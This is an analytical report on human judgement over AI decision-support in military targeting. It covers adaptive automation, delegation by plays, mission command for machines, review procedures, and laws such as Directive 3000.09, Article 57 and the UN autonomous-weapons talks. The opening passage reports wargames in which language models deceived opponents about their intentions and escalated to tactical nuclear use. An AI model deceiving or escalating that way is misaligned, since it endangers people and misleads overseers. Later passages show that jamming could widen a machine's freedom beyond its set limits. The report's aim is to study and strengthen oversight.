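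At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted. The newer models were still not peaceful, but they were much more sophisticated players than older ones. They deceived each other about their intentions and reasoned at length about what the opponent believed.

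The finding most relevant to tempo is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. This is probably because a known last turn changes the incentives, not because of anything like panic. A player who is losing has nothing to gain by waiting, and an opponent soon loses the chance to retaliate. An officer who tells a model that the enemy will act by midnight also creates a deadline, and may get a more aggressive recommendation without realising that the wording produced it.

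The 95% comes from games in which Payne put nuclear powers in severe crises and offered nuclear weapons on a ladder of possible moves, so it does not estimate how often AI would start a nuclear war. No people played under the same rules. If experts had used tactical weapons in 90% of such games, the models' 95% would mainly reflect how the game was set up. The models also worked only from text, had no population to lose and decided alone, whereas in a government, advisers and leaders would normally consider a model's suggestion before anyone gave an order.

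There is a little evidence about how people respond to such a suggestion. In the War College exercise on the Chinese cyberattack, the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. They had time to discuss it, and a single class proves very little, but their result is consistent with Lamparth's comparison.

Simulations are better at showing what changes a model's advice than at predicting wars. A headquarters could run the same simulated crisis 200 times with its own model, then 200 more times with one sentence added: "The enemy will decide within the hour." If the added sentence changes the recommendation from a blockade to an air strike in half the runs, the officers need to know that before they type that sentence in a real crisis.

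## Which arrangements keep human judgement effective?

An officer who knows that a model gives harsher advice under a deadline still needs time to question that advice and the authority to refuse it. Researchers and soldiers have proposed many ways to provide both. Each deals with a particular failure and has a drawback, usually that it takes more time or staff.

### Software that steps in when people are busy

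A fixed division of tasks may suit an average hour, but a headquarters can have five quiet hours followed by 20 minutes of chaos. Adaptive automation aims to prevent overload without leaving people idle the rest of the time. The software takes over tasks when its user is overloaded and hands them back when the load falls.

The software needs something to trigger the change. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list four basic triggers: a critical event, a drop in the user's performance, a physiological sign of strain, and a prediction from a model of the user. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that an event trigger fires whether or not the user has spare capacity. They also see many unsolved problems in using brain activity as a trigger.

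In the 2009 experiment, 16 young adults supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. They also answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that moved. In some missions they had no help. In others, software took over target identification halfway through, either for everyone (fixed help) or only for people who had noticed too few map changes (adaptive help). People noticed 23% of later changes without help, 43% with fixed help and 58% with adaptive help. They also rated their workload lowest with adaptive help.

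This is good evidence that the software helped, but weaker evidence that making it adaptive did. The 16 people flew 64 missions with adaptive help, and in 60 of them the software took over at the same point as in the fixed condition. People got the same help in nearly every mission, so the gap between 43% and 58% probably has some other cause, such as chance.

The way a task is handed to automation may affect how well people exercise judgement. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do several simulated tasks at once while software either offered to take one over or did so automatically. The aviators understood the situation better and relied on the automation more sensibly when the handover was voluntary. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons raised their workload, so the researchers recommend showing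 explanations only on demand or in selected phases of a flight. The study tested multitasking, not judgements about targets, but it suggests that filling an officer's screen with explanations could add to the officer's workload.

Voluntary handovers have a weakness too, because people tend to misjudge their own workload and performance, according to research cited in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). It therefore seems sensible for the software to offer the handover and the person to decide whether to accept it.

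*The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation* warns that adaptive automation can also make the system unstable, because people are already adapting to the task. For example, an analyst speeds up as the queue grows, the software detects good performance and hands work back, and the analyst falls behind again. A minimum interval between handovers would reduce these swings.

In the targeting cell, adaptive software could take over sorting video or writing logs. It should not take over approvals, because that would remove the human check during the hours when most targets arrive.

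### Calling a play

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposed that the person should control the division of work by delegating to software as a coach delegates to a sports team. A coach calls a play that everyone has practised instead of telling each player where to run. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002), a play consists of a goal and a set of acceptable behaviours for each player.

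Delegation of this kind requires the person and the software to share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones. An officer could order the software to "watch the warehouse", and it would send up two drones, keep them away from the school and report every truck. The officer could also specify one detail, such as the road to watch, and leave the rest to the software.

Plays should reduce automation surprise because the officer starts the sequence and knows its limits. They also help settle what the software should display. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that an automated system cannot save people work if they have to follow everything it does. With an agreed play, the software can report mainly when it departs from the plan.

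Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays with six pairs of video-game players who had no military experience. Each pair shared several simulated drones. In a city, players took 33 seconds to attack an important target with plays and 65 seconds by hand, but on an open road the times did not differ significantly. Players also marked 66% of civilian vehicles correctly with plays and 58% by hand.

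However, players answered fewer chat messages when they used plays (55% against 64%), perhaps because the plays narrowed their attention. The difference between their overall scores, 66% with plays and 62% by hand, was not statistically significant. With a different set of aids, which helped them manage the drones' cameras, players were as fast in the city as they were with plays. But they attacked important targets correctly only 32% of the time with those aids, compared with 60% with plays, so measuring speed alone would have missed the difference.

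Fern and colleagues attribute the benefit to a close match between the plays and the tasks, and warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to fit a situation that keeps changing. Base defence may suit plays better, because similar tasks recur. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe a US Air Force prototype that let operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

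The main cost is writing, rehearsing and revising the plays. A hurried officer may also call the nearest available play when none really fits.

### Command instead of control

Armies have an older way to handle unforeseen tasks, called mission command. A commander states what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to apply this to machines in place of "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Constant oversight needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam.

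In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. It presents three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, to report if it becomes too exposed, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and is within its limit. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision once contact returns.

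Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, because waiting beside the tree could kill the patient. But the vehicle gained freedom because it had lost contact. If an armed drone worked the same way, an enemy could loosen the limits on it by jamming its radio.

Orders to a machine should therefore specify which limits it may relax when it can't reach anyone, such as journey time, and which it must never cross, such as the boundary of the area where it may fire. They should also specify what it does while it is out of contact. For example, an ambulance can carry on, while an armed drone can turn back.

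Nobody has tested the proposal, which rests on doctrine and this story. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines. They also write that researchers have not defined what it means for a machine to understand an intent, let alone measured it. In the story, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander, but a language model could do that fluently and still apply the orders wrongly. The commander would learn more by giving the machine five invented situations before it leaves and checking what it would do in each.

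### Setting limits before the fight

Michael Santoro, who writes on AI governance at Santa Clara University, would move the most important judgements earlier still. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. They watch how each van moves, when it appears and how close it comes to known threats. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

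In either case, someone has to decide how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid attacking an innocent driver. Santoro wants doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability to set this balance, not whoever is on duty. During the fight, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing. They would no longer be the main safeguard against individual errors.

One could object that conditions change after someone has set the limits. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data to handle, a single hurried operator is unlikely to do better. This reply is strong when the operator sees only what the software sees, but weaker when the operator can wait or knows something the software doesn't, such as that today is market day.

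The loss of the Tornado in 2003 illustrates the risk, because the jet fitted criteria that Patriot's programmers had chosen in advance.

Watching for system-wide failure also has limits. Suppose the detector normally marks about ten of every 200 vehicles as military, and one night it marks 24 of 200. Chance would almost never produce such a jump, so an operator should investigate, although the cause could be either an enemy convoy or false detections caused by snow. But one hospital wrongly included among 1,000 targets would hardly change any average, so someone has to look at the individual target to find that error.

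CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system, and prepare forces to adapt its settings as conditions change. One way to do this is to make each limit expire. The detector's threshold could lapse after three days, at the first snowfall or when civilians return to the town, and an officer would then have to renew it. This would interrupt officers, possibly at a bad moment, and it achieves nothing if they renew the threshold without reviewing it.

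### Checks at the moment of decision

When an officer has time to decide, small changes in procedure can make the check more independent. To guard against automation bias, for example, the officer can study the images and record a judgement of "military", "civilian" or "unsure" before seeing the software's judgement. The West Point cadets, who answered first, followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students, who received the advice first. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and the people who deferred to a robot's random opinions had also answered first.

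Recording both judgements also shows which targets need more time. Suppose the officer and the software are each wrong about ten targets in 100. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 18 targets and are both wrong about one, so a second reviewer who examines only the 18 can find nearly all the mistakes. If they tend to misjudge the same buildings, they might disagree about only ten and both be wrong about five, which the reviewer would miss. The method requires a person to assess every target in full, so a headquarters may have to reserve it for strikes.

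A second source of information helps only if it is independent of the first. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, describes a decision to open fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

Suppose an officer starts with even odds that a site is military, and each independent report that it is multiplies the odds by four. Three such reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If all three reports trace back to one intercepted call, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A display should therefore show where each report came from, so that the officer does not count the same call three times.

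It should also show how old the information is. If 2% of the buildings in a town change use each month, about 6% will have changed after three months and 38% after two years. The date shown should be when someone last observed the building, which may be much earlier than when a clerk last updated the file. The aviators' experience suggests that this date should appear beside the target, while longer explanations can be one click away.

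A headquarters can test whether any of these checks work by planting errors, but it must plant many to get a precise answer. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. If ten analysts together catch 160 of 200, the range for their pooled rate narrows to about 74–85%, but pooling can hide one analyst who misses nearly everything. Someone must also make sure that no planted target reaches a firing unit.

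Reviewers who spot an error must then feel free to act on it. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, describes a cashier who insisted that a paperback cost over a thousand dollars because the screen showed that price. The cashier's job was to report the price without questioning it.

An analyst whose superiors count completed targets is in a similar position. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a ten-minute form, a reviewer with 29 minutes per target loses about a third of that time by refusing. It would be better to make approval and refusal equally easy, leave refusals out of performance reviews and have a colleague re-examine a sample of them. Some sound targets would be lost, and Hawkins's anecdote can't show how many bad ones these changes would stop.

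Practice without the software protects the skills that all these checks depend on, but it needs spare staff. If each analyst works one shift in five without it, the cell could lose up to a fifth of its capacity. A load of 0.9 would then rise to about 1.13, and the backlog would grow.

### Staffing, dissent and the power to stop

A headquarters therefore needs enough reviewers for the checks it has promised, and those reviewers need to be free of other duties. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, confirms that competing tasks lead to complacency. Twenty reviewers who also answer telephones provide less checking than 20 who only review.

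CSET also recommends requiring operators involved in lethal operations to pass examinations, and certifying their units regularly. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" to document software flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority. These proposals are practical because they resemble existing military safety programmes, but CSET offers them as recommendations, not as trial results.

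None of this helps much if everyone shares the same mistaken assumption. A headquarters can give a small team the job of finding reasons not to strike. Ordinary reviewers check whether the file supports an attack, while this team looks for evidence against one, such as the vegetable market, and can order another drone flight. It has to start from the raw reports, because a summary that left out the market would mislead it too.

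The investigation of the *Gettysburg* criticised the crew for challenging the captain too little. That is a reason to want such a team, but it doesn't show that one would have worked, especially within a minute. Colleagues may also learn to ignore people whose job is to object. The headquarters should therefore record how many strikes the team changed and whether later images supported its objections.

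Finally, one named person on each shift should be able to stop the firing process without asking permission. The *Gettysburg* fired its two missiles 40 seconds apart, so someone who needed 15 seconds to notice the mistake, ten to decide and ten to pass on the order could have stopped the second launch with five seconds to spare. Crews can rehearse this and time themselves. The risk is that a mistaken order to stop could let a real missile through.

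### Two decisions, two divisions of work

Suppose a headquarters has 60 seconds left to launch an interceptor at a missile approaching a base. It also has two days to decide whether to strike the suspected rocket warehouse. Both decisions go through the same seven steps, but a designer could divide those steps between commanders and AI very differently in each case.

| Step | Missile approaching a base | Strike on the warehouse |
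|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar searches; people set its coverage beforehand | Software flies the drones; analysts choose what to watch |
| Identifying | Software combines radar and IFF, and shows whether IFF is working | Analysts judge the original images before seeing the software's labels |
| Assessing | Software applies criteria that officers wrote for this area | Analysts, a lawyer and the dissenting team examine the evidence |
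| Choosing | Software selects an interceptor | The officer compares ways to strike with waiting or doing nothing |
| Approving | An officer approves if time allows; otherwise software fires under limits set beforehand | A named officer approves each strike |
| Acting | The interceptor guides itself | The crew takes a last look and can call off the strike |
| Checking | People review the logs, including near misses | Analysts who did not propose the target study the result |

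The hardest choice in the missile case is whether to wait for approval. Suppose a correct shot counts as 1 and a mistaken one as −20, the ratio used earlier for an airliner. Suppose also that the officer never rejects a correct shot. With 60 seconds, the officer catches half of the software's mistakes and answers too late 5% of the time. With 15 seconds, the officer catches 10% of the mistakes and answers too late 90% of the time. If the answer is late, nobody fires, which counts as 0.

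| Time to decide | Share of flagged targets that are hostile | Average value without approval | Average value with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 95% | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| 15 seconds | 95% | −0.05 | About 0 |
| 60 seconds | 99.5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 15 seconds | 99.5% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A person can add very little in 15 seconds, so automatic fire is a good choice only if the identification is reliable enough. At 95% reliability, automatic fire is slightly worse than never firing. To reach 99.5%, officers might have to close a sector to friendly aircraft, test the IFF equipment and add a second sensor. They therefore have to exercise most of their judgement hours before the missile arrives, and permission to fire automatically should lapse if IFF fails or a friendly aircraft enters the sector.

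Reversible actions need much less certainty than irreversible ones. Software can sound a siren or turn a launcher towards the threat without approval, because a mistake causes only a few minutes of disruption.

Suppose the software is right about 80% of buildings like the warehouse, and that a correct strike has a value of 1 and a mistaken one −10. Striking without a check then has an average value of −1.2. A two-hour review that catches 60% of the errors raises this only to about zero, even if the chance that the rockets leave in the meantime is just 2%. If the dissenting team then catches half of the remaining errors without adding delay, the value rises to about 0.4.

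Now suppose the rockets will leave in 20 minutes and a hurried review catches only 20% of the errors. The value falls to about −0.8, so the officer should let them go. Better information could reverse that decision. If a drone has filmed people unloading rockets, and such evidence is right 98% of the time, the value is about 0.8 with the same hurried review.

A shortage of time can justify automatic fire at a missile, but not a strike on a building that no person has checked. Software can identify many missiles from their speed and path, and officers can make the task easier by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area. Whether a building is military depends on what people are doing inside it, which sensors may not show.

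Ramos makes a similar distinction, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean but not in close combat on the ground. Using them in the air is riskier than this suggests, since both the Patriot batteries in 2003 and the *Gettysburg* were firing into airspace full of friendly aircraft.

Some choices in the two designs have solid support. An anti-ship missile moves too fast for a person to approve a response in the last five seconds, and accident inquiries document what happened when crews lacked a working IFF reply. Experiments, mostly with students, cadets and simulated work, support recording a judgement first and keeping reviewers free of other tasks. Expiry dates, easier refusal and the dissenting team are based on reasoning from known failures.

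The penalty of 20 for a mistaken shot is a moral and political judgement that can't be determined by experiment. If the penalty were 100, waiting for approval would clearly be better whenever 60 seconds were available, even in the closed sector (0.71 against 0.50). A commander who doesn't choose this number leaves it to whoever sets the software's threshold.

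## What do current rules require of human decision-makers?

Current rules cover who must exercise judgement, over which decisions and with how much care. None specifies what penalty a commander should assign to a mistaken shot. The rules differ widely in legal force, and several barely cover software that only recommends a target.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision-support software? |
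|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The Pentagon, as internal policy | Not directly |
| Duty to take feasible precautions | People who plan or decide on attacks, as law | Yes, like any other source of information |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nobody legally, though more than 50 states have endorsed it | Yes |
| British policy on dependable AI (2024) | The Ministry of Defence, as internal policy | Yes |
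| UN text on autonomous weapons (2026) | Nobody yet | Perhaps, if it operates together with a weapon |
| US-China statement (2024) | Nobody legally | Only for the decision to use nuclear weapons |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

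The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have said at the UN that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. In their view, judgement means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not include manual control. An officer who sets a gun's firing criteria and is asleep when it fires hours later could therefore have exercised enough judgement, which is close to what Santoro recommends.

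Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Its display must show its status in a form that trained operators can readily understand. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle may not pick new targets if it loses contact with its operators, so enemy jamming doesn't give it more freedom to choose targets.

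The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems, including supervised defences that protect a crewed ship or base from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright.

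The 2023 text was still being debated in July 2026, when Tan (2026) called for updating its definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No revised version appears to be public as of early December.

### The same software, with and without a review

The directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it therefore leaves out the software that now shapes most AI-assisted strikes.

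A drone that uses a recognition program to find and attack rocket launchers by itself would normally need both senior reviews. If the same program is used in a headquarters, where it adds launchers to a list and an officer approves each one after ten seconds, the directive does not require those reviews for the program. A missile fired at a target the officer chose is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator selected the target. The directive classifies the weapon by whether a person made the selection and does not specify how much that person must know.

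Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. The extended version would make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, require operators to review each such target carefully at every stage of targeting, and subject the software to the legal review that new weapons receive. It would also require keeping logs and the model's written reasoning.

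Naming an accountable person and keeping logs would be easy, and the logs could give researchers the records of real decisions they lack. Reviewing every target at every stage is much harder. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example could not properly check each target even once. The memo also calls for written reasoning that is faithful to how the model reached its answer, but gives no way for a buyer to verify this.

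### Faster adoption and a new command

American policy in 2026 has mostly promoted wider military use of AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy requiring his department to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In it, he also declared that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Weaver (2026) reports a presidential order in June with the same aim in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

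Officers still have a duty to judge a strike under the preference for speed and the 30-day target, but both affect how well they can do it. Analysts need time to learn where a new model fails, and they may never have enough if their headquarters changes models every few months.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct forces from several services in a region or for a particular function. Each service will set up a component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command was still taking shape in December, when Vincent (2026) described guidance with deadlines for the next steps (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines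 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A new command changes who directs autonomous forces, but Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands too. The command could help if it collects reports of failures from every service and sends warnings back. It could also become an advocate for the systems it runs, and then someone else would have to judge whether those systems are ready.

The dispute with Anthropic was over whether a supplier may also limit how the military uses AI. The January strategy called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that law and military policy should determine how forces use a tool they have bought. Anthropic held that its models were not reliable enough to use in weapons without human oversight. A developer may well know more than its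 customer about how a model fails.

The ban affected the division of decisions less than the publicity suggested. While it was in place, Central Command used Claude to generate and rank targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The military always decided how long an officer studied each target. The Pentagon has since moved to other suppliers, so a company's limit holds only while its customer has no good alternative or its competitors insist on the same terms.

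### What the law of war asks of the person who approves

The law of war applies regardless of what software an army uses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm is excessive. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

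Many governments define "feasible" as practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty therefore grows with the time and information available. An officer who has two days and a drone overhead should look at the suspected rocket warehouse again, check when anyone last observed it, and ask about the market. If the rockets will leave in 20 minutes, fewer checks are feasible, but the officer still needs enough evidence that the building is a military objective.

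Article 57 does not forbid relying on a machine's recommendation, any more than on a scout's report, but the reliance has to be reasonable. An officer who knows that the detector mistakes snowploughs for launchers would have trouble defending a strike based on its label alone when the original image was easy to check. The protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that places such as schools are in civilian use. The US strike on a school in Minab, during the war on Iran, shows why the age of a file matters to this duty. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes the strike as probably the result of outdated data.

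The law is harder to apply when a headquarters creates its own shortage of time. An officer with 14 seconds to review each strike can do very little. But if a commander chose to plan 1,000 strikes with too few reviewers, a longer check was feasible when the commander made the plan. A defender of the commander could reply that striking 1,000 targets at once had military value, which the definition of "feasible" allows armies to consider. The text doesn't settle how much checking armies may give up for that value.

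It is also uncertain how far the duty extends beyond the person who clicks "approve". An officer who raises a detector's threshold for a campaign is arguably helping to plan attacks. A programmer who chose the scoring formula a year earlier, with no particular attack in mind, is much less clearly one of the people Article 57 describes.

### Rules about automation bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is one of the few international texts to name automation bias. Endorsing states agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements suited to the context and mitigate the risk of that bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. China and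 Russia have not endorsed it.

Training is also a weaker remedy than the provision implies. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A government could also comply with the provision by training operators well, but then give them a workload that leaves no time to apply what they learned.

British policy has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 a directive called JSP 936 set requirements for AI across the ministry, including software that does not itself attack targets, and made named senior officers responsible for its ethical risks. The directive would cover a British counterpart to Maven even if an officer approved every strike. But "context-appropriate"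 is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate", so the main advantage of the British policy is that someone has to consider how much human involvement decision-support software needs.

NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, cover AI in general. Allies commit to clear human responsibility, and to being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The principles leave each ally to decide how quickly someone must be able to do that.

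### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. On 4 September 2026, their expert group agreed on elements for a possible future instrument. The group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, without intervention by an operator.

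In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that this description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as one enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A drone sent to attack "any launcher in this valley" would fit the description, since it decides which objects are launchers and which to hit.

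An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could cover much looser networks, where one sensor finds a candidate target, an analytical program checks it and a weapon elsewhere attacks. If so, the text might cover some targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, though it is not clear that governments intended this.

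Delegates argued longest about the human role. The July draft called for "human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgement". Israel's delegate argued that the older phrase could suggest that people must control a system continuously while it operates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Britain also preferred the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one kind of control. Bangladesh's delegate worried that the text would let human involvement become remote or procedural.

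The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can do so partly by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an operation. The ICRC regards these measures as a minimum for every user, while Canada's delegate did not consider them obligations that must all be met together.

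In August the ICRC had asked for two stricter limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus, which is no longer a military target once it stops carrying troops and returns to normal service. The warehouse poses the same problem, because it is a military target only while it holds rockets.

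None of this binds anyone yet. On 21 November the convention's review conference failed to agree to start treaty negotiations, because the convention works by consensus and the United States, Russia and others objected. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts instead have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes separate UN discussions on other military uses of AI, which are at an earlier stage.

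### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification and covers only that final decision, not the warnings and assessments leaders would rely on to make it. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions.

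The extra word covers people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. If software had replaced Petrov, the Soviet leader could still have made the decision to launch, but in response to a false warning.

A false report can also start a crisis long before anyone considers using nuclear weapons. Keating describes a case, reported by CNN, in which US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war on Iran because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. How the analyst used the AI is unknown, so we can't tell which safeguard failed. But people were making the decisions, and a promise of human control over nuclear launches would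 not have applied.

### How strict should the rule be?

The ICRC and most governments at the talks want a binding standard of human control. They have a good case that the word "appropriate" lets each armed force judge its own practice. Panama's delegate added that without human control it may be impossible to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime.

One proposal would require that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate raised the clearest practical objection, that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. A rule that required approval for every shot would certainly lead to more deaths in a large drone attack.

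This objection is strong against a rule requiring a human to approve each shot, but much weaker against the ICRC's limits. An interceptor that fires only at missiles, in one sector, for one night, could meet those limits without last-moment human approval. The ICRC's proposals would be a greater military disadvantage on the ground. If an enemy moved rockets in ordinary lorries and jammed all radio links, an autonomous drone could not lawfully attack them under the "by nature" restriction, even if its software identified them correctly. Supporters accept this disadvantage because the next lorry may be carrying civilian goods. A government that expects to fight an enemy outside the treaty may be unwilling to accept it.

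Keating, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, and Hill and Gerras make a criticism that applies to both camps, which is that a person who lacks time and information can satisfy a rule requiring approval and still catch almost no errors. The approval at least identifies someone to hold accountable. But if an officer had 20 seconds and a summary that omitted the market, the officer's signature may put the blame on the person least able to have found the error and spare the commander who set the pace.

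A stricter rule would set conditions that an inspector could measure, such as the number of reviewers for each 100 planned strikes, the share of planted errors they catch, or the maximum age of the latest observation of a target. None of the rules above sets such a figure. Fixed figures have drawbacks, since an officer can spend a required ten minutes on the wrong image, and a limit that suits warehouses would make no sense for missiles. Armed forces could set different figures for each kind of target and test them in exercises. Outsiders would struggle to verify any of them, because the records that show how carefully officers check targets also reveal how an army finds them.
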